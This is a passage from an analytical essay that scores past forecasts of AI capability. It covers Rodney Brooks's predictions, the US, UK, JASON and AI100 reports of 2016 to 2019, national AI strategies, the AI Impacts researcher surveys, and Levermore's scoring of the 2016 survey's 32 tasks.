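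Brooks's scorecard is much better evidence than a collection of famous blunders, because he fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. But many of his predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if the event comes early. He wrote that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent, so the prediction is safe, but a date of 2020 would have been just as safe. The scorecard is good evidence that Brooks was seldom too pessimistic, but it cannot show that he was too optimistic unless he also gave a latest date.

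Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts this as correct, since language models became the next big thing in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017, but he admits he had no idea what it would be. A stricter judge might not give him the point, because language models are deep neural networks, and Brooks himself treats them as the next step in the same line of research in his essay on time scales.

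In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks marked seven more predictions as settled before their dates. One was that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He had seen no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks, so he ruled out a deployed robot within eighteen months. This no-change forecast is probably a good one for machinery that has to hold a frail person safely. The machine-learning researchers of 2022 reasoned similarly about school history essays and were wrong within months. Unlike software, a working robot still has to be manufactured before it can spread.

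Brooks also grades his own predictions. The volunteers' verdict on Kurzweil suggests that this is risky, but Brooks is at least willing to mark himself down. He expected people to be using conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025 and now says this was too optimistic.

### What the record supports discounting

The claims made by Simon, Musk and Hinton are memorable because they were bold. Prospect, for example, recalls Hinton advising people to stop training radiologists. The assessors accused of continuity bias were mostly committees, survey respondents and superforecasters, whose typical forecasts were far less bold. Armstrong and colleagues suspected that experts who publish predicted dates may differ from the rest of their field, but found only one piece of evidence for this.

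This matters because the right discount depends on the forecast it is applied to. Someone who hears Musk say 2025 and plans for 2035 is probably being sensible, but adding ten years to a cautious panel's date may correct for optimism that the panel has already removed. A reader who thought that AI predictions are always too optimistic would have lowered the MATH forecast from Steinhardt's contest, which was already far too low.

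The old predictions were also about human-level AI, world championships and working robots, while the forecasts that proved too low in 2021 and 2022 were mostly about test scores. A low success rate among the old predictions is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of test scores.

Defenders of cautious forecasts can answer that every generation finds a reason to think the historical record doesn't apply to it. When a reader suggested that generative AI might spread in ten years where older technologies took fifty, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said there was no reason to believe it except the wish to live in special times. The history he cites gives his reply some support on how fast a technology spreads through the economy. But he could give the same reply to a claim that was right, so it doesn't help an assessor recognise the few claims that deserve belief.

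Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer. They suggest depending less on forecasts, since a government that notices changes quickly does not need to predict all of them. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen effects, and they are developing tests to give early warning when AI agents cross important thresholds.

The case for cautious forecasts is weaker where there is less time to respond. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but does not accept that its dangers will be ordinary. Replying to him in their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They still prefer stronger defences to restrictions on what companies may release. But the delay that makes cautious forecasts about employment look sound is much shorter for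 misuse, so an assessor of misuse needs to get the capability forecast right.

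## What national AI strategies and advisory reports of 2016 to 2019 assumed

AI capability mattered a great deal to governments, but their first AI strategies contain few forecasts of it. A few officials gave a time frame, as the White House did in 2016 when it wrote about the next twenty years. More often, officials and their advisers made assumptions without a time frame, such as that each AI system would do one job. Many strategies contain nothing about future capability, because ministers wanted to know how much to spend on research and training and who should receive the money.

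The clearest mistake in these documents is an undated assumption. Such an assumption is harder to score than a dated forecast, which eventually proves right or wrong, but it can still lead a government to prepare for the wrong thing.

### Human-level AI as a matter for later decades

The period's clearest dated forecast is in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. In a covering letter dated 12 October, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans in broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years. In the main text, the council agreed with a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was "at least decades" away.

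The twenty years end in October 2036, so the forecast is still open. If "very unlikely" meant a chance of about 10 per cent, an earlier arrival would give the forecast a Brier penalty of 0.81.

Some of the evidence the council cited in 2016 did not support so low a figure. One footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now, which does not amount to a consensus on "at least decades". The council also cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over the 24 years to 2040 would be about 42 per cent by 2036. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it may have had good grounds for trusting industry more.

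The council gave historical reasons for caution. In its footnote on past optimism, it cited Herbert Simon's failed chess prediction and the early promises about machine translation, which had become usable only in the previous few years. It warned readers against seeing a machine solve one task and imagining one with much broader abilities. But the council also reported that the pace of progress in image recognition had surprised AI experts. The best system's error rate on a well-known test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for people. The council did not weigh that surprise against the old failures in its footnote.

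*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, handles the history more carefully. The committee noted that some accounts exaggerate the hype of the 1960s, when many computer scientists made far more moderate predictions. It also recalled that James Lighthill, reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, correctly doubted that general-purpose AI would be achievable in the twentieth century.

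The committee itself thought that general AI had made "little to no progress" and that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It considered the real opportunities and risks more mundane, though still pressing. In January 2026 the Lords debated superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). But a change in what politicians discuss does not prove that the committee misjudged the technology of 2018.

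JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reached a similar view in a study for the Department of Defense, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). JASON described a revolution in AI but saw "no present signs" of a corresponding one in general AI, and advised the department to keep its spending on general AI modest. The department's four questions about general intelligence all concerned the state of the science at the time, not when the necessary breakthroughs might occur. When asked whether those breakthroughs had already occurred, JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no."

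JASON's conclusion also depended on which research it counted as general AI. It treated general AI as a small research area within the study of knowledge representation and reasoning. People working under that name may well have made little progress, but the general-purpose systems of the 2020s came out of language processing, which JASON listed as a separate subfield. JASON also noted that an expert in one subfield might know rather little about another.

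These judgments were not fully independent. JASON supported its own by quoting *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues 2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), written by a panel of 17 experts that included Rodney Brooks. In the quoted passage, the panel thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The White House report also cites the panel, and the Lords' "little to no progress" rests on written evidence from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge. If all these bodies turn out to have been too cautious, they will have made fewer independent errors than the number of reports suggests.

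### One system for each job

Advisers' assumptions about ordinary AI mattered more for policy than their views on human-level machines. According to AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), AI systems were specialised, and each application needed years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council similarly described narrow AI as a set of separate problems that seemed to need separate methods. The Council said this had made it infeasible to turn a solution to one problem into generally intelligent behaviour.

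Both descriptions fitted the systems of 2016. AlphaGo could not read a scan, and nobody could get it to by giving it instructions. But the descriptions failed as a guide to the next few years. By 2020, GPT-3 could take on many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The council had expected narrow systems to overtake people on more and more tasks, but it had assumed that the kind of technology would stay the same.

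This is the strongest evidence of continuity bias in the documents, though it concerns only one development, the general-purpose language model. In the advisers' defence, almost nobody else foresaw it either. The transformer did not appear until 2017, and a panel that confidently predicted a universal text system in 2016 would have needed luck to be right.

JASON came closer than the others to anticipating later progress. Its report included a street scene in which a computer could pick out the people, estimate their poses and recognise that one was playing an accordion. Computers at the time could not discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. JASON saw no clear line between these abilities, and thought it "by no means impossible" that a data set covering enough human activity would let deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, discuss the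 tip bag plausibly. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures in ordinary language because it had been trained on an enormous record of human activity, much of it text.

JASON did not build this possibility into its advice, perhaps partly because of its view of training data. It found that deep neural networks depended "today" on large labelled data sets, such as thousands of animal pictures each tagged with the animal's name, and that other methods could replace the labels only in special cases. A language model avoids most of this labelling because it learns by guessing the next word in a text and checking the guess against the actual word. The word "today" was a fair hedge, since JASON had not claimed that the dependence would last.

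The assumption that each job would have its own AI system also shaped advice on regulation. The Lords committee thought that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to oversee AI in their own sectors. According to the committee, the Royal Society had also favoured a sector-by-sector approach in 2017. The US council wanted policymakers to first check whether existing rules covered a product's risks. Its main examples were cars and aircraft.

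That arrangement suits a program that reads chest X-rays, because a medical regulator knows what harm a wrong reading can do. It works less well for a chatbot that both gives medical advice and writes contracts. Medical and legal regulators can each judge part of its use, but neither has an obvious claim to examine the model before its release. The advisers were writing about a world without general-purpose models, and had not made a decision to exempt them from such an examination.

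### Whether deep learning would run out

The Lords committee also worried that Britain was relying too much on deep learning. Some of its witnesses thought the method would not keep delivering advances at the current rate. It needed large data sets and a lot of computing power, which was no longer getting cheaper as quickly. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics suggested that progress might level off "once all the low hanging fruit has been picked". The committee also reported a warning from Hinton that the deep learning revolution might be ending.

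Several witnesses said that transfer learning, in which a computer applies what it learned in one setting to an apparently unrelated one, was difficult. The committee noted that DeepMind had successfully applied its Go program to chess, but judged that transfer was still mostly hard. In June 2018, two months after the committee reported, OpenAI published the first GPT. The company trained a network to predict the text of thousands of unlabelled books, then adapted it with little change to question answering and several other language tasks. Google published BERT in October.

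The witnesses who expected a slowdown because of the limits they saw in deep learning were wrong about the next several years. If they had assumed that the recent past would continue, they would have correctly forecast further rapid progress. The committee, rather than these witnesses, pointed to earlier AI booms that had ended in disappointment, and it thought the excitement of 2018 was unlikely to last indefinitely. It also thought that interest and investment would probably persist this time because companies were already using AI in real products, and that has largely proved correct.

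JASON had similar doubts about computing power. It expected each new generation of chip manufacturing to give about 20 per cent more operations for the same energy, compared with 180 per cent in earlier decades. It thought better chip designs and more efficient networks would supply most future gains. Both improved, but developers also worked around the limit by buying far more chips. JASON had partly anticipated this, since it found that a growing share of the leading research was possible only for large organisations with big data sets and many processors.

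JASON wrote that deep learning was not "the only or final answer" and would more likely become a building block in hybrid systems. This prediction is hard to score because almost any later system could count as a hybrid. Reasoning models combine a language model with reinforcement learning, a way of training by rewarding success, and JASON had named reinforcement learning as a rapidly advancing area that deep learning's fame might overshadow. But the language model is still a deep neural network trained on enormous amounts of data, and it performs most of the functions that JASON thought would need other components.

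The Lords committee's practical advice was sounder than its witnesses' forecast. It wanted government and universities to support fields beyond deep learning, which was already well funded. It argued that researchers have often backed the wrong method. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had dismissed neural networks as "sterile", and Hinton had revived them just as most of his colleagues were investing in expert systems. Funders who cannot tell where the next advance will come from have good reason to support several methods, particularly when private companies are already paying for the most popular one.

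### Faster expectations for cars and robots

The same advisers expected too much of autonomous vehicles and robots. The AI100 overview, which considers a typical North American city in 2030, says that autonomous transport will "soon be commonplace". The panel expected that once cars drove better than people, city-dwellers would own fewer of them and live further from work. It even described traffic jams and parking problems as becoming obsolete. In their chapter *Transportation (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) thought that the change might come suddenly enough to surprise the public, and that flying vehicles and personal robots were also likely by 2030.

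The forecasts about 2030 still have four years to come true. The forecast that driverless cars would "soon" be commonplace across North America has already failed on any ordinary reading of "soon", since ten years later they carried passengers in some cities but were not commonplace across the continent.

JASON wrote in January 2017 that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that policy was holding them back more than technology was. Yet in a later chapter of the same report, on military uses, it expected autonomous ground vehicles to need at least another decade of challenging work. It added that civilian cars were only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions, after millions of hours of experiments and training on the roads.

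That later chapter gives a much better explanation. A car may have to choose between old and new lane markings after roadworks, drive in snow or on an unmarked road, and avoid careless children and windblown rubbish bins. Engineers can solve each problem, but there are a great many slightly unusual situations, and the car has to handle all of them. JASON observed that meeting 80 per cent of a need was sometimes enough for a commercial product, but that many military systems also needed the remaining 20 per cent. A car on a public road needs it too, which JASON overlooked when it called the technology ready.

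The Stanford panel was more cautious about robots in general. It expected technical limits and the cost of reliable machinery to confine commercial robots to narrowly defined jobs for the foreseeable future, and most are still confined to such jobs. The panel was optimistic about language. Nanowerk (2016), a technology news site, reported that the panel expected computers to grasp the connotations and intent behind words in addition to their literal definitions. Language models now recognize sarcasm and indirect requests well enough in use to support this prediction, regardless of how one defines "grasp".

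The Stanford panel expected rapid change on the roads but assumed that each AI system would go on doing one job. This is difficult to explain by a general habit of expecting little change. The difference may reflect what people could see at the time, since in 2016 they could watch a prototype car drive itself down a street, but no prototype of a general text system existed.

### What officials were supposed to watch for

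The National Science and Technology Council supplemented its forecast with milestones. It had asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI might be approaching, and it published their answers.

Some researchers expected AI to broaden gradually until one system could handle many loosely defined tasks. Their example, a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person, did not exist by 2026.

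Others advised watching for a single method that could replace several. The transformer fit this description within a few years. Developers used it first for translation, then for other language tasks, and later for images, speech and protein structure prediction, all of which had previously needed different designs.

Still others looked for progress on specific technical problems, most often transfer learning. The council imagined a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly. In November 2016, a month after the report, Google researchers described a network that could translate between language pairs absent from its training data. GPT-3 matched most of the rest of the description in 2020, and by 2023 chatbots available online could write poetry in Russian.

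Officials who checked this list in 2020 would have found strong signs of change on two of the three counts, only four years into a twenty-year forecast. The lack of progress on the third, a robot, might have reassured them, but it would have been sensible at least to reconsider the forecast. The researchers had a good idea of what change would look like, even though the council thought it unlikely to come soon.

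The council already had a subcommittee that could monitor AI progress. The White House had chartered the subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA, and from seven White House offices. Recommendation 10 was for the subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on AI, especially on milestones, and to update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced. Recommendation 11 was for the government to monitor other countries' progress. Recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon.

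It is less clear how much of this monitoring happened. The Obama administration left office three months after the report. In May 2018 the Trump administration created a Select Committee on AI, and in November 2019 federal officials published a progress report on AI research. It described the work that agencies were funding under the government's research plan but did not review the 2016 milestones. Officials could still have tracked the milestones without publishing the results, because Recommendation 10 was only that the subcommittee "consider" informing the public.

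Companies did not have to comply with the request, so for most of the period officials depended on what companies chose to tell them. The council had warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose the size of GPT-4 or the data and computing power used to train it. That October, President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest new models to give the government information about their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

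### Strategies that set budgets and targets

Many of the other documents from 2016 to 2019 contain no forecasts that can be scored. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence summarised five British reports from the 18 months before its own, which it said covered digital skills, open data, data governance, immigration policy and ways to help companies adopt AI. One of them, a government-commissioned review by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the executive Jérôme Pesenti, made 18 recommendations for building up the British AI industry. The Lords inquiry had a similar purpose. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), which announced the inquiry's findings, is mostly about Britain's chance to lead by putting ethics first.

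In March 2017, Canada's government set aside 125 million Canadian dollars, mainly to attract and keep AI researchers at institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. France's strategy grew out of a March 2018 report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, which recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence and making more data available in those fields. The European Commission's plan of April 2018 called for public and private investment in AI to reach at least 20 billion euros by the end of 2020. Governments can meet or miss such spending goals without forecasting what AI will be able to do.

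Germany's strategy of November 2018 was more explicit. It distinguished "strong" AI, with abilities equal to or beyond a person's, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, and the government chose to base its policy on weak AI. This choice implied that planning for strong AI could wait, but the strategy gave no date by which events could prove that wrong.

The plan that China's State Council published in July 2017 came closest to a timetable. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and a trillion in 2030, or about 20 per cent a year in both five-year periods.

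The plan's goals were targets that the government intended to help meet, so missing one might reflect poor execution more than poor foresight. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. This suggests that China had reached or nearly reached the front in some technologies, but the goal was easy to meet because it did not specify which technologies or how many. The plan set ambitious goals for China's place in the world but did not specify what AI systems anywhere would be able to do.

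Silence of this kind cannot count as an underestimate, but some of the spending may still have been based on the assumption that AI would stay narrow. Villani's proposals for sharing data in chosen sectors made sense if each hospital or transport system needed its own AI trained on its own records. They were less useful for building a language model, whose developers could start with public text. But hospitals still need good records to test whatever AI they buy, so the policy did not depend entirely on that assumption.

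### Scoring the statements

The table lists the main checkable claims about capability, along with a few that show why some claims can't be checked. A description of AI in 2016 is marked wrong only if the report used it as a guide to later progress. "Untestable" means that the wording has no agreed measure or allows almost any outcome. JASON's remark about the tip bag was only about what was possible, but it can be marked right because the thing it described has since happened. Its remark that deep learning "may" affect general AI only modestly can't be proved wrong, because "may" also allows for a large effect, though later progress has made the remark look less plausible.

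Of the 17 claims, six have been right so far, four are wrong, five are still open and two are untestable. Two of the wrong claims underestimated software, and the other two overestimated self-driving vehicles. Each pair concerns a single development, so the four amount to roughly two independent misses, which is far too few to show a general bias in either direction. However, the assumption about narrow systems had the widest consequences for policy.

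| Claim | Source | Date | Outcome by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad human-level intelligence is very unlikely within 20 years | National Science and Technology Council | October 2016, runs to October 2036 | Ten years remain | Still open |
| General AI is at least decades away | National Science and Technology Council | October 2016, cannot be right before 2036 | No agreed test | Still open |
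| Machines will overtake people on more and more tasks | National Science and Technology Council | October 2016, undated | They have done so in many language and mathematics tests | Right |
| Each AI application needs its own specialised system | AI100 | September 2016, undated | One language model can do dozens of jobs | Wrong: too slow |
| Computers will grasp connotation and intent in language | Nanowerk, on the Stanford panel | September 2016, undated | Language models do this in ordinary use | Right |
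| Autonomous transport will soon be commonplace | AI100 | September 2016, "soon" | Driverless taxis run in some cities | Wrong: too fast |
| Flying vehicles and personal robots are likely in a typical city | Stone and colleagues | September 2016, runs to 2030 | Four years remain | Still open |
| Robots will stay in narrowly defined commercial jobs | AI100 | September 2016, "foreseeable future" | Most still do | Right so far |
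| Policy limits self-driving vehicles more than technology does | JASON | January 2017, present tense | Years of technical work followed | Wrong: too fast |
| Autonomous military ground vehicles need at least a decade of work | JASON | January 2017, runs to January 2027 | Three months remain | Still open |
| Enough data might let deep learning discuss the tip bag | JASON | January 2017, undated | Models have answered such questions since 2023 | Right |
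| Deep learning may affect general AI only modestly | JASON | January 2017, undated | The most general systems use deep learning | Untestable |
| Only large organisations can do a growing share of leading research | JASON | January 2017, undated | A few large companies train the leading models | Right |
| General AI has made little to no progress | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | April 2018, present tense | No agreed measure of progress | Untestable |
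| Deep learning will not keep advancing at its current rate | Witnesses to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | April 2018, undated | Language and reasoning models followed | Wrong: too slow |
| Interest and investment in AI will persist | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | April 2018, undated | Both have grown enormously | Right |
| China will be the main centre of AI innovation | China's State Council, as a target | July 2017, runs to 2030 | Four years remain | Still open |

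## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, and how it turned out

In the spring of 2016, a few months before the White House published its report, the research project AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to forecast AI progress with the dates and probabilities that most official strategies left out. It has repeated the survey three times. The main question was when machines will surpass people at every task, and it is too early to check those answers. But the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to see whether the researchers underestimated progress on them.

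### How the date for human-level AI moved

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

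Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They had written to 1,634 people who published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10 per cent chance within nine years (by 2025).

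The survey that the White House cited, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), had produced earlier dates. Its median was 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts used a more demanding definition, partly because it feared that people had read the old one as a fairly low bar, so its later dates don't mean that researchers had become more cautious.

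In late 2019 Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and several colleagues asked about 300 researchers when machines would be able to do every, or almost every, task that people can do now. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Zhang and her colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was too small to rule out random variation. GPT-2 and BERT had already been released, but these researchers evidently did not take them as a sign that human-level AI was closer.

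AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences again in 2022, then expanded the survey to six conferences and journals in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 answers. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

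| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, whose article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) also explains the low response rate. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed the people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but the 13-year shift that Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report between 2022 and 2023 implies 2060.

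Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, although those years included the transformer and GPT-3. It then moved 13 years closer in fourteen months. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to the earlier ones, so a change of wording can't explain the shift. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT and GPT-4, which changed Bengio's mind in the same period. But AI Impacts also surveyed a wider group of people in 2023, which may account for some of the shift. The 2024 survey again drew on six venues, so the further five-year shift is easier to attribute to changed opinions.

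The forecasts in the older surveys were too late only if the newer ones are closer to the truth, which nobody can check yet. The direction of the revisions provides an indirect test. People who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they keep reacting too little. The AI Impacts series contains two sizeable revisions, both towards earlier dates. If each direction is equally likely, an unbiased group would produce that pattern one time in four. The test would need several more surveys to be informative, and the small group that Zhang's team re-interviewed moved towards later dates.

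### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. It defined full automation of labour as the point when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching this point within 122 years.

The two answers contradict each other. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation must therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the researchers expected it 77 years later.

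The contradiction is even larger in the answers about the next 20 years. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI in that time was 10 per cent, while the median chance of automating all occupations was 0.01 per cent. The respondents also thought machines would take 50 years to have an even chance of doing an AI researcher's job, but only 40 years to have an even chance of doing every task, which would include AI research.

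The order of the questions may be part of the reason. People in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. "Every task" brings no particular job to mind, so it may be easier to imagine machines managing it. Some respondents may also have considered law, custom and what customers would accept, even though the question was only about whether such machines could exist, which would make the later date partly a forecast of deployment.

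The gap has persisted since language models arrived. It was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, and according to Portfolio the survey team still can't fully explain it. Someone quoting the latest survey can therefore cite a real result for either 2042 or 2098 as the year researchers expect machines to match people.

The forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. In 2016 AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50 per cent likely, and their median answer was 40. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 40 years, and their median answer was only 30 per cent.

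This difference also affects the forecasts for narrower tasks. When respondents gave years, 28 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. When they gave probabilities, only 16 did. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer and reported 20. A critic can therefore use the years to argue that researchers expected too much, or the probabilities to argue that they expected too little.

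### What a single median can mean

The dates in the table come from an average of all the responses, not from a typical respondent's answers. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and averaging involve judgments, so different analysts can get different dates from the same answers.

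Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2035 and the other half were certain that it would arrive in 2095, the average curve would stay at 50 per cent for the sixty years in between. The reported forecast could then be 2061, even though no respondent expected HLMI to arrive that year.

The actual disagreement in 2016 was less extreme but still large. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those from North America. A survey with a larger share of respondents who had studied in Asia would therefore have reported an earlier date, even if everyone's views were the same. Seniority and number of citations did not predict respondents' answers. Experts also disagree about narrower questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)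 describes a 2025 survey that asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The top quarter of experts thought this at least 81 per cent likely, and the bottom quarter at most 30 per cent.

The same review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. In 2016 Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving the survey's subject out of the invitation. They then compared respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and region. The 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its sample from. Those researchers see new systems first, and if they expect faster progress than academics do, having too few of them in the sample makes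 the published date too late.

This makes it hard to judge the officials of 2016 by the surveys. The White House thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people within 20 years. That agrees well with the survey's median estimate of a 10 per cent chance of HLMI over the same period, but the combined forecast reached 10 per cent after only nine years. Officials who had waited for the survey could have used it to support their own view, a much bolder one or a much more cautious one. A single median date is therefore a poor basis for policy without the wording of the question and the spread of the answers.

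### Levermore's scoring of the 32 tasks

The narrower tasks are a much better test. Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored all 32 in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey.

The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't see what a laboratory could do if it tried, so Levermore (2023) checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by the time he was writing. To allow a year for the work, he compared the results with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

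Levermore used the answers of respondents who gave their forecasts as years. Their median forecasts implied a chance of less than 10 per cent for four of the 32 tasks, 10 to 49 per cent for 20, 50 to 89 per cent for seven and about 90 per cent for one, which was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. He estimated that, taken together, the forecasts implied about nine achieved tasks. He judged that ten had been achieved, and was 90 per cent confident that the right number was between seven and fifteen. On his figures, the average forecast was 29 per cent and 31 per cent of the tasks were achieved, so the researchers' forecasts were too low by two percentage points.

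For the Brier score, Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about. This turned 24 of them into 10 per cent, seven into 50 per cent and one into 90 per cent. Six tasks in the lowest group had happened, three of the seven in the middle group, and the one at 90 per cent. The score is therefore:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

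Levermore first published a score of 0.19. He corrected it two days later, after changing his verdicts on the computer game StarCraft II and on explaining a machine's moves in a game.

He then calculated how the forecast would have scored if the researchers had been more or less optimistic across the board. Multiplying every predicted waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, also made the score worse, at 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones.

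This is the best evidence against a general continuity bias. AI Impacts had fixed the questions in advance, on topics ranging from robotics to songwriting, and Levermore scored every one. If researchers had expected too little of AI in general, making all their predicted dates earlier should have improved the score.

The researchers' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.22 they would have got by giving every task a 25 per cent chance. They were roughly right about how many tasks machines would manage, but much worse at predicting which ones. They did have some idea which, because Levermore got a worse score of 0.31 when he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, though he reports only one shuffle.

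Levermore also concluded that text generation and coding had moved faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Four tasks were given at least an even chance and didn't happen, all of them in games or robotics: beating the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen, beating the best people at new levels of Angry Birds, beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. Six tasks were given a lower chance and did happen, five of them involving language or code: transcribing speech in a noisy room, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining a machine's moves in a game. The sixth was turning a short video of a scene into a view from another angle. The forecasts could therefore have been biased about language even though the total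 was balanced, because errors elsewhere happened to offset that bias.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

The 2016 survey's question about Go was when a machine would beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". AI Impacts told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of a machine managing this within 8.5 years. People often misquote this as a forecast that machines would take about another decade to beat the best players at all, but AlphaGo had already beaten Lee two months before the survey began. In 2017 DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger than the original after about five million games, which is still a hundred times Lee's total.

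StarCraft II is a similar case. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it received much of its information directly from the game, whereas the survey required a machine to play from video of the screen. A more lenient judge might have given the researchers credit for that forecast.

Levermore was also strict about school essays. The task was to write a history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". ChatGPT had been writing plausible essays since the previous November, but history teachers who marked some of them gave middling or poor grades, so Levermore counted the task as not done. He later calculated that reversing this verdict would leave the researchers' score at 0.21 and put the scores for the later and earlier versions of their forecasts at 0.28 and 0.27, so his main result doesn't depend on the essays.

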